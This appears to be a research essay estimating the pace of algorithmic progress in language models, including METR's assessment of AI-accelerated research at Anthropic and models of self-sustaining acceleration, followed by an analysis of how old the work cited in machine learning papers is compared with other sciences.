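In data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold improvement per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate doesn't depend much on the exact equation. Combining the ten best of about 90 versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, though the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

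Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times from better methods, while training compute grew about a million times. Compute therefore accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also used a method from game theory that averages how much each factor reduces the loss, and attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to compute.

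Both splits are rough. Developers adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. No pair of models in the data directly shows a gain anywhere near 22,000. The fit also can't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text.

### Why the later estimates are higher

The benchmark-stitching paper, which put models and benchmarks on one capability scale, has its own estimate. Ho and colleagues assumed there that a model's capability *C* rises with the logarithm of its training compute *F*:

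*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ in size, so methods can't explain their differences in capability. The average *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed to reach the same capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

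That estimate ranges from 1 to 50, mostly because *k* differs across the three families. Using Llama 2's *k* gives about 4 times a year, while using Llama 3.1's gives about 20. When *k* is smaller, compute explains less of the improvement, so more of it is attributed to methods. At the central value, methods supplied 0.30 of the 0.55 units that frontier models gained each year, slightly more than half.

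| What stays fixed | Compute halves every | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, models retrained | 15 months | 1.7 times |
| ImageNet accuracy, statistical fit | 9 months | 2.5 times |
| Language-model loss, statistical fit | 8.4 months | 2.7 times |
| Capability on the stitched scale | 4.6 months | 6 times |
| Benchmark score, compute for running the model | 7.6 months | about 3 times |

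The last row covers inference, which means running a finished model. Genewein and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that inference improves by a factor of about 3 a year for models whose parameters anyone can download, based on the prices companies charge. Those prices fell by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, depending on the analysis, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so more efficient inference doesn't necessarily mean more efficient training.

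The figures of 2.7 and 6 could both be right because they cover different stages of training. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text after pre-training, the first stage, and left out everything developers do afterwards. Benchmark scores also reflect the later stages, where reasoning models made much of their progress. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The ranges around the two figures also overlap widely, and Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

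### Gains that grow with scale

All these estimates are totals and don't show which inventions produced the improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain.

They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and swapped in older versions of its parts one at a time. Then they measured how much extra compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. The parts were:

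- the activation function, a simple formula the network applies to its intermediate results
- the positional encoding, which represents the order of the words
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which determines how large the parameter changes are at each stage of training
- the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes

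Learning-rate schedules made almost no difference. Activation functions and positional encodings helped a little. Normalization and optimizers helped more, though each saved less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time while updating a memory. Multiplying the gains from the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the measured figure by published estimates for better data (3 times), better ways of splitting text into pieces (1.6 times) and networks that use only some of their parameters on each piece (2 times) gives a total of about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

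Most of the missing gain appears only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But improvements to transformers since 2017 reduced the compute needed by about the same factor at every size.

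Apart from the portion that no model can remove, loss falls as a power of compute. This removable loss is *aC*^(−*p*) for an LSTM and *bC*^(−*q*) for a transformer, where *q* is larger because the transformer improves faster as compute grows. To match an LSTM trained with compute *C*, the transformer needs an amount proportional to *C*^(*p*/*q*). Its advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, is therefore proportional to *C*^(1 − *p*/*q*), which rises with *C*. If *p* is two-thirds of *q*, the advantage grows as the cube root of *C*, so multiplying *C* by a thousand makes the advantage ten times larger.

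The other change whose value depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data should grow as fast as the model. The older advice came from experiments on small models. Following it wastes little compute at that scale, but progressively more at larger scales.

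Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the explained gain, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| The other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Factors multiply, so it makes more sense to compare them by counting doublings. A factor of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, or 81% of the 14.4 doublings in the original estimate of 22,000. The remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, many small improvements that nobody tested, or errors in the extrapolation.

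Those errors could be large. The trend lines start at training runs of 10^16 operations, about a millionth of the 2023 budget, so a small error in their slope becomes a large one at that budget. Researchers also stopped tuning LSTMs years ago, so a well-tuned large LSTM might do better than the extrapolation suggests. The direct experiments establish that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the figure of 352 is much less certain.

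### Progress that follows compute

Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but its measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing afterwards because companies trained larger models. If compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and the advantage grows as the cube root of compute, the advantage grows by a factor of 1.6 a year. Plotted by year, that gain looks like steady algorithmic progress, even in years when nobody invents a new method.

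The measured rate therefore depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use the same modern design. Compared with an LSTM, these models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year. Compared with an ordinary transformer, it doesn't improve, because the modern design is twice as efficient at every size. Both figures are correct, but neither is a forecast of how much better next year's methods will be than this year's.

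This makes the split between compute and methods in the definition of effective compute less clear. If companies had stopped increasing their training budgets in 2018, they would have lost the extra compute and also much of the gain that studies attribute to better methods. Small laboratories did miss much of that gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for models trained with about 10^16 operations, methods improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would imply.

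It also suggests that very few papers account for most of the measured progress. The field publishes thousands of papers a year, but the 2017 transformer paper and the 2022 Hoffmann paper together account for 88% of the explained gain. By this estimate, the fastest-moving part of machine learning still depends mainly on the transformer, a nine-year-old design.

Other researchers disagree about how concentrated the progress was. Genewein and colleagues attribute efficiency gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 46, which is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years. However, their equation assumed that the transformer reduces loss by a fixed percentage, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that it improves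 faster with scale. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem like better evidence on this point, at least for network design. They are weak evidence about training data, which the experiments didn't vary.

Counting saved operations also misses papers that were useful in other ways. Some of the tested changes made training more stable, which matters a great deal when a run costs millions of dollars. FlashAttention made training faster without reducing the number of operations. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, made language models useful to the public without reducing the computation needed for pre-training. A method whose value grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment, so researchers often can't tell which papers will matter until someone runs a large experiment.

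### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Gundlach and colleagues tested no methods newer than 2023, before AI systems did much research. The best outside evidence for the recent period comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

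The main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

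Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with no change in the rate before or after. That argument is hard to maintain when the unreleased models are included.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The lower figure fits better with the public record on the index, which rose steadily by about 15 points a year from 2024 to the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with that steady rise, because a company that starts behind can speed up for a while without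 the overall record speeding up.

METR guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the rate went from 1 to 1.9, then 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. The same calculation with the all-developer figure gives 1.3 times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

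Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Cotra notes that they covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speed-up, and Mowshowitz notes that they covered its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. It says that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

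So the public case consists of an index with a wide range of possible speed-ups, plus the judgment of people who saw evidence that isn't public. Their access makes their judgment more credible, but it would be more credible still if a second group had seen the same evidence and reached the same number.

### Google DeepMind's report on its own pace

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

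A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded much more positive. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google DeepMind released several new models that autumn, so the situation may have changed. But AI could also do a large share of the work while the company's rate of progress stays the same, if each improvement takes more work than the last. The interview isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the October measurements are better evidence than his remark.

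Google DeepMind's result shows that having AI write most of the code is not enough to double the rate of progress. It doesn't refute METR's result, since one company may use AI more effectively than another.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

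1. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods. AI-assisted research speeds up the methods and leaves compute growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra continues with 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need compute. If labour and compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour. Methods that improve 2 to 3 times as fast then require 4 to 9 times as much labour.
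3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same speed-up needs more and more labour to maintain. After several months of it, Cotra thinks the current figure may be around 10 times.

Cotra means that every researcher would do ten days of work, including thinking and reading, in one day. Hiring ten times as many people wouldn't have the same effect, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

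Two formulas express the first two steps. Let *g* be the overall speed-up, *s* the share of earlier progress that came from methods, and *a* the exponent on labour. Then methods must speed up by a factor of *m* = 1 + (*g* − 1)/*s*, and researchers by a factor of *m*^(1/*a*).

| Overall speed-up from AI | Share from methods | Exponent on labour | Speed-up of methods | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
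| 2 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 3 | 7.4 |
| 1.72 (80% of METR's 1.9) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| 1.32 (80% of METR's 1.4) | 1/2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3 for methods assumes that methods supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. The benchmark-stitching estimate supports the lower end of that range. The 2024 study's figures would give methods a smaller share and therefore require an even larger speed-up of researchers. The overall speed-up matters most, and METR's own analyses disagree on it. The exponent matters less than one might expect.

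Code output offers a rough check on the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, eight times the code makes them √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with the analysis.

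That estimate hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, and it stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions. If code substitutes easily, researchers will have shifted time into coding, and part of the eightfold increase comes from those extra hours. If it substitutes poorly, they will have shifted time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than 8 times as productive and freed a lot of time for other work.

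The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial with open-source developers in early 2025, AI-assisted changes were very roughly 1.8 times as long as unassisted ones. After correcting for that and assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code the most, Kwa gets a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times, below Kwa's central estimate of 2.5.

These figures are far below 10. Putting 2.8 into the formulas, with methods and labour each at one half, gives an overall speed-up of about 1.3 times, which matches the bottom row of the table. If researchers had become 10 times as productive while code output rose 8 times, AI would also have had to speed up the rest of their work about 12 times, which seems unlikely for spring 2026. The number may have been much higher by October, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times,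 and AI surely helps with more than code.

Cotra also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. This is weak support, because people's impressions of their own speed can be unreliable. In the METR trial, developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although, unlike Anthropic's staff, they had little experience with the tools.

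Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the recent speed-up happened because reinforcement learning opened up gains that took less effort to find. If so, researchers didn't need to speed up as much as the formulas suggest. But where better methods owe their value to larger training runs, AI assistance can't accelerate that part of progress unless compute grows faster. It then has to accelerate the rest even more to produce the same overall speed-up.

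If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, a speed-up of between 3 and 10 times seems plausible for Anthropic's researchers in October 2026. In every version of the calculation, AI has to speed up researchers by considerably more than it speeds up progress, as Cotra argues.

### Can the speed-up sustain itself?

AI-assisted research could accelerate further if better models make researchers faster still, or it could slow as ideas get harder to find. METR reported no bottleneck that would obviously stop it over the next year. Davidson is more cautious. A doubling of progress without faster growth in compute does show that extra labour can appreciably speed up research. But a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit progress later, as labour grows further ahead of the compute available.

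Tadepalli models what self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require if computing hardware and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. In this model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, because the tasks that only humans can do would eventually limit progress if only efficiency improved, and the same compute would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improved.

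Tadepalli estimates how many times capability and efficiency each double when cumulative research effort doubles. If the number is above one, each round of progress adds enough research effort to make the next round faster. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of simulations. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't be used to settle Davidson's worry about experiments.

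The rate of efficiency progress, for which the published estimates differ by a factor of ten, was the largest source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

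## How old is the work that machine learning papers cite, compared with other sciences?

Machine learning papers cite younger work than papers in mathematics or physics do, but this difference is fairly recent. Until about 2013, the references in machine learning papers were about as old as those in many other sciences. Over the next several years they became much younger, while references in parts of physics and mathematics grew older. Researchers who have measured the change agree on its direction but not on how large the gap is now, mostly because they count different papers as machine learning.

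### Journals before deep learning

In *Confronting the Myth of Rapid Obsolescence in Computing Research*, the software engineering researcher Dag Sjøberg used journal data from 2003 to 2007 and found a citing half-life of 7.5 years for computing journals. An earlier study had put the figure at four years and concluded that computing was a fast-moving field, but it covered only two journals and four issues of one conference's proceedings, whereas Sjøberg had data on 382 journals. Individual computing journals had cited half-lives from 1.7 years to more than ten, so the result from such a small sample depended heavily on which journals were chosen. The cited half-life of computing research was also rising, from 7.1 years in 2003 to 7.4 in 2007, the fifth-largest increase among 22 disciplines.

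Sjøberg also checked 307 sets of conference and workshop proceedings and found an average citing half-life of 5.9 years. The figure for journals was 1.6 years higher, and their longer delays probably account for about one year of that. Conference papers also had shorter reference lists, averaging 16 references against 27 in journals, which leaves less room for older work. Sjøberg compared computing with other disciplines using journals only, so it is less certain that computing's conference papers were typical too.

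These figures describe computing as a whole, but Davis and Cochran (2015), in *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, list artificial intelligence separately in data on 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013. AI journals had a mean cited half-life of 6.91 years, slightly above the 6.5 years for all journals. The mean was much higher in mathematics (9.91 years) and lower in particle physics (5.93) and cancer research (5.58). The AI half-life grew by about a tenth of a year annually. Half-lives rose in 91% of the 229 subject categories that Davis and Cochran could follow through the whole period.

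So before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) took over the field in the years after 2012, AI research was being cited for a little longer each year. Nothing in the journal data suggests that the field cited unusually recent work.

### Language processing after 2014

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, have studied their field's references in particular detail. For *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh, Rungta and colleagues collected 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of the field's conferences, workshops and journals, and looked up their references in Semantic Scholar, a free database of research papers. About 62% of the citations were to work from the previous five years, and about 17% were to work more than ten years old. The cited work was most often one year old, and beyond that age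 the number of citations halved about every four years.

The mean age was 6.01 years over several decades, but the median age mostly rose from 1990 to 2014 and then fell. The old-citation share followed the same pattern, reaching about 30% in 2014 and dropping to about 17.5% by 2021, the lowest in the series. (The overall figure of 17% is lower, probably because it leaves out references that were exactly ten years old.) The 2014 share was similar to that of computer science at the time. According to Singh and colleagues, Verstak and colleagues at Google had found that 28% of the references in computer science papers from 2013 were at least ten years old.

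Bollmann and Elliott (2020), in *On Forgetting to Cite Older Papers*, found the same turning point in a smaller dataset of 8,722 papers from the field's main conferences and journals. The mean age of a citation fell from 7.69 years in 2013 to 5.53 in 2019, and the median fell from 6 years to 3. Citation ages still overlap a lot between years, as a work cited in a 2012 paper, picked at random, has only a 59% chance of being older when cited than one from a 2019 paper.

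Bollmann and Elliott also counted each paper's references to work at least 15 years old, and the average hardly changed between 2010 and 2019. The number of references to work no more than three years old grew. A paper that cites four old works among 20 references has an old share of 20%, while a later paper that cites four among 40 has a share of 10%, although its authors may have read just as much old work.

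Longer reference lists explain much, but not all, of the fall that Singh and colleagues measured in the share of citations going to old work. They found that papers in 2021 had 42% more references than papers in 2014. If the number of old references per paper had stayed constant, their share would have dropped from 30% to about 21% (30/1.42). It actually dropped to 17.5%, so by this rough calculation about 70% of the decline came from longer lists. The rest came from papers citing about 17% fewer old works. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Bollmann and Elliott's steady count, since they stopped at 2019 and counted only references at least 15 years old.

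Reference lists have grown in other sciences too. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the average number of references grew in all five disciplines they covered, including mathematics and physics. In computer science, the average reference section grew from 682 words to 1,261, though the number of references seems to have levelled off recently. Longer lists can't fully explain why the cited work is more recent, because authors could have added older papers. In language processing, they mostly added papers from the previous three years.

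Researchers have also changed which old papers they cite. In each year after 2010, more than half of the citations to work at least 15 years old went to papers that nobody in Bollmann and Elliott's sample had cited in 2010. The 1997 paper that introduced the LSTM was the third most cited old paper in 2019, but nobody in the sample cited it before 2014. Citations to old work also became concentrated on fewer papers. Many of them go to a few early works on neural networks, so a steady number of old references is weak evidence that researchers still read widely in the older literature.

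### Fifteen fields on arXiv

*Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) applied one method to 15 fields to find out whether language processing was unusual. Nguyen and Eger took about 300,000 arXiv preprints posted between 2013 and 2022, sorted them by main category, and looked up their references in Semantic Scholar. They averaged the ages of the references within each paper and then across papers.

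| arXiv category | Mean age, 2013 | Mean age, 2022 | Change | Median age, 2013 | Median age, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 | −30% | 7 | 4 |
| Language processing | 10.90 | 6.15 | −44% | 7.5 | 3 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 | −38% | 7 | 4 |
| Computer networking | 7.33 | 6.77 | −8% | 5 | 4 |
| Algorithms and data structures | 12.95 | 14.23 | +10% | 9 | 9.5 |
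| Statistical methodology | 13.26 | 14.68 | +11% | 8.5 | 10 |
| Particle phenomenology | 10.34 | 13.66 | +32% | 5.5 | 8 |
| Differential equations | 14.93 | 17.17 | +15% | 10 | 12 |

Particle phenomenology is the part of physics that works out what particle theories predict for experiments. In 2013 its references were younger than machine learning's on both the mean and the median, but by 2022 they were older by about six years on the mean and four on the median. Slightly more than half of the change in the mean gap came from phenomenology, whose mean rose by 3.3 years, while machine learning's fell by almost as much.

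At both dates, networking papers cited more recent work than machine learning papers did, so citing recent work is not unique to machine learning, even within computer science. Machine learning is much more distinctive in how quickly the age of its references changed.

Nguyen and Eger report that the mean age for AI fell from above 12 years to below 7. That average includes a fourth category, which arXiv calls "artificial intelligence", whose mean fell from 17.61 years in 2013 to 12.21 in 2014. The category received 1,383 papers in 2013 but 663 in 2014, so someone may have posted a batch of older papers in 2013. If a paper written in 1995 were dated 2013, its references would appear 18 years older than they were when it was written. Without this category, the average of the other three falls from 10.45 years to 6.56, a drop of 37% instead of 45%.

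The starting values for the other categories aren't very reliable either. The 2013 figure for language processing comes from just 219 papers and is 3.2 years higher than Bollmann and Elliott's mean for the same year. By 2019, when there were thousands of papers, the median was 3 years in both studies, and the means were about a year apart. Bollmann and Elliott discarded references more than 50 years old, which probably explains some of the difference in the means.

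Semantic Scholar also marks some citations as highly influential, mainly by counting how often the citing paper mentions the cited work. In machine learning, the mean age of these citations fell from 9.9 years to 6.89, a drop similar to that for all citations. The work that papers discussed most also got younger, so passing mentions of the latest preprints can't account for the trend.

Nearly all of the decline happened before 2020. From 2020 to 2022, the mean age in machine learning fell from 7.68 years to 7.46, then rose to 7.61, and the median in computer vision rose from 3.5 years to 4. Nguyen and Eger expected the arrival of ChatGPT to lower the ages again in 2023, but thought the decline might soon reach a limit.

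### Why a larger database shows a smaller gap

Wahle and colleagues got a very different result. They sampled roughly 1% of the papers in each field from OpenAlex, an open database of about 240 million papers, and averaged over 1980 to 2023.

| Field | Mean age of citations, 1980–2023 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 9.44 years | ± 0.14 |
| Medicine | 9.47 years | ± 0.13 |
| Engineering | 9.53 years | ± 0.14 |
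| Machine learning | 9.63 years | ± 0.12 |
| Computer science | 10.14 years | ± 0.16 |
| Physics | 10.75 years | ± 0.16 |
| Mathematics | 11.52 years | ± 0.16 |
| History | 14.90 years | ± 0.28 |

In these figures, the work that machine learning papers cite is as old as the work cited in medicine and engineering, and only 1.9 years newer than the work cited in mathematics. In Nguyen and Eger's 2022 figures, it is 9.6 years newer than the work cited in differential equations.

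Part of the discrepancy comes from pooling four decades of papers. In Nguyen and Eger's data, cited work averages 7.8 years old in machine learning and 12.0 in particle phenomenology when all papers from 2013 to 2022 are pooled. That gap is about 4 years, compared with 6 in 2022 alone. Adding the decades before 2013, when machine learning wasn't yet unusual, would probably shrink it further.

Pooling several decades can't be the main reason, though, because Singh and colleagues did the same and found a mean of 6.01 years for language processing, 3.4 years less than Wahle and colleagues found. The more likely cause is that the studies counted different papers. OpenAlex assigns about 965,000 papers to language processing, more than 13 times as many as the ACL Anthology holds. It assigns 82.6 million papers to computer science, about a third of the database and well above the 58.8 million in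 medicine. A paper can belong to several fields, so a hospital study that uses a classifier may count as both medicine and machine learning. Such broad labels make the averages of different fields more alike.

The results also depend on which fields are compared. Nguyen and Eger used one large category from each science outside computing. For mathematics they used differential equations, where papers may well cite older work than mathematics papers in general. Wahle and colleagues covered mathematics as a whole.

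The arXiv figures are the better guide to the papers that machine learning researchers write and read, and the two studies of the ACL Anthology support them. However, the mean citation age itself is uncertain by two or three years. The AI papers from 2018 to 2022 in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) had mean citation ages of 4.8 to 5.1 years, depending on who funded them, while machine learning preprints from those years averaged 7.5 to 8.0.

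The average age of the work a field cites also depends on how much it cites other fields. Wahle and colleagues found that machine learning and language-processing papers cite newer work from their own field than from other fields. The engineering work that language-processing papers cite is about 4 years old on average, while the mathematics and linguistics work is about 13. A field can therefore have a low overall average and still rely a good deal on old mathematics.

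### Are other sciences citing younger work too?

Up to 2013, most sciences were citing increasingly old work. Wahle and colleagues think this trend has since reversed across much of research. In their data, the share of citations to work more than ten years old peaked around 2015 in linguistics, 2017 in mathematics, and 2020 in psychology and sociology. Across all 20 fields, it has fallen by 2.2% from its 2019 peak. Machine learning and language processing had larger declines, of 5.5% and 12.8%, both since about 2015. Adjusting for the growing number of papers made these declines only slightly smaller. Wahle and colleagues call the declines relative, but they may be in percentage points, because the 12.8 figure is so close to the drop of 12.5 percentage points in Singh and colleagues' data.

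The arXiv data don't show a decline in mathematics or particle physics. In differential equations, the median age of references rose from 10 years to 12, along with the mean. The two studies therefore can't be reconciled there by supposing that the oldest references got older, which could raise the mean even as the share of old references fell. The studies must cover different papers, and a decline in mathematics as a whole could coexist with a rise in one large branch of it.

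References in other fields can also become younger temporarily. In arXiv's category for population biology, which includes epidemic modelling, the median age of references fell from 10 years in 2019 to 5 in 2020. The number of papers more than doubled that year, presumably because of COVID-19. By 2022 the median was back up to 9.5 years. In machine learning, the median age did not recover in this way, at least through 2022.

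More recent evidence is mixed. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, followed 71,133 researchers from all fields who had published as first author in every year from 2023 to 2026. They scored each abstract for signs of AI-assisted writing and compared the score with the one predicted for that author and field. Among researchers whose abstracts consistently showed at least as many signs as predicted, the adjusted mean age of references fell from 9.75 years before 2023 to 9.01 in 2025–2026. Among those whose abstracts consistently showed fewer, it barely changed, from 10.50 to 10.60.

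This looks more like a split among scientists than a general turn toward new work. The writing tools don't explain the whole difference, because the two groups already cited work of different ages before 2023. Chen and colleagues don't break the ages down by field, and they note that differences in how quickly each field's literature turns over could produce a similar pattern.

Economics papers may even be citing older work than they used to. Across 24 series of working papers, *AI and the research assistant* (2026) gives a median reference age of 7 years in a historical sample and 8 in a contemporary one.

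No series on machine learning as broad as Nguyen and Eger's seems to extend to 2026, and the newer figures cover narrow topics. For example, *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) covers three areas of language-model research, in which papers from 2025 cited work that was on average between 3.6 and 5.0 years old. Those ages are below the 6.15 years for language processing in 2022, but two of the three areas are only a few years old, so their papers had little older work on the same topic to cite. It is still unknown whether the field as a whole has stayed on the plateau of 2020 to 2022.

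## Do references get younger simply because the field is growing?

Growth partly explains why references are recent. Most papers in a fast-growing field are new, so even an author who picked references at random would cite mostly recent work. But if a field grows at a steady rate, the age of its references should stay the same, so growth can make references younger from one year to the next only if it speeds up. Machine learning's growth did speed up, but mostly after its references had already become younger.

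### A model with two rates

Suppose a field's yearly output grows at a continuous rate *g*. For every paper that appears now, e^(−*ga*) papers appeared *a* years ago. Suppose also that an author's chance of citing any particular paper falls at a rate *k* as the paper gets older. The number of references of age *a* is then proportional to

e^(−*ga*) × e^(−*ka*) = e^(−(*g* + *k*)*a*)

This is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/(*g* + *k*) and a median of 0.69/(*g* + *k*). Because the two rates add, you can't tell from the ages alone whether a field has many new papers or loses interest in old ones quickly.

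The table uses *k* = 0.07, which means that the chance of citing a given paper halves about every ten years.

| Yearly growth | Mean age of references | Median age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 years | 9.9 years |
| 5% | 8.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 18% | 4.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 33% | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

The last row matches machine learning on arXiv. In Nguyen and Eger's data, yearly submissions rose from 696 in 2013 to 13,754 in 2022, a twentyfold increase. The natural logarithm of that increase, divided by nine years, is 0.33. (Compounded, a continuous rate of 33% means 39% more papers each year.)

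The librarian Maurice Line made the same argument in 1970, when libraries used citation ages to decide which old journals to throw out. In Traag's example of Line's correction, references have a median age of 7 years and the literature grows by 5% a year, so interest in any one paper takes almost 14 years to halve. A library that threw out its journals after 7 years would be doing so much too early.

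### Why machine learning's references are older than the model predicts

The references in machine learning preprints from 2022 had a mean age of 7.6 years, three times what the model gives. Even if authors had no preference for new papers (*k* = 0), growth of 33% would give a mean of 3.0 years. To get 7.6 years, *k* would have to be about −0.20, meaning that authors' preference for a paper increases as the paper ages.

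Part of the problem is that arXiv exaggerates the growth. Its numbers also rise when researchers who used to publish elsewhere start posting there, as Nguyen and Eger suspect happened in economics. In language processing, arXiv submissions rose 32-fold, but submissions to the main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rose only fivefold, from 664 to 3,378. At that growth rate, 18% a year, the model gives a mean of 4.0 years and a median of 2.8. The observed values were 6.15 and 3, so the model's median is about right but its mean is still too low.

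The model fits the median age of references but not the mean, which suggests that some references are much older than the rest. It leaves out lasting classics and other fields, because it assumes that every paper fades at the same rate and that researchers cite only their own field. If half of machine learning's references follow the model, with a mean age of 2.5 years, and the other half go to classics and slower fields, with a mean age of 13, then the overall mean is 7.8 years and the median 3.6, close to the observed 7.6 and 4. The mathematics cited in language-processing papers is about 13 years old, according to Wahle and colleagues. Half may be too large a share for the older references, but a smaller share could fit if the model assumed slower growth.

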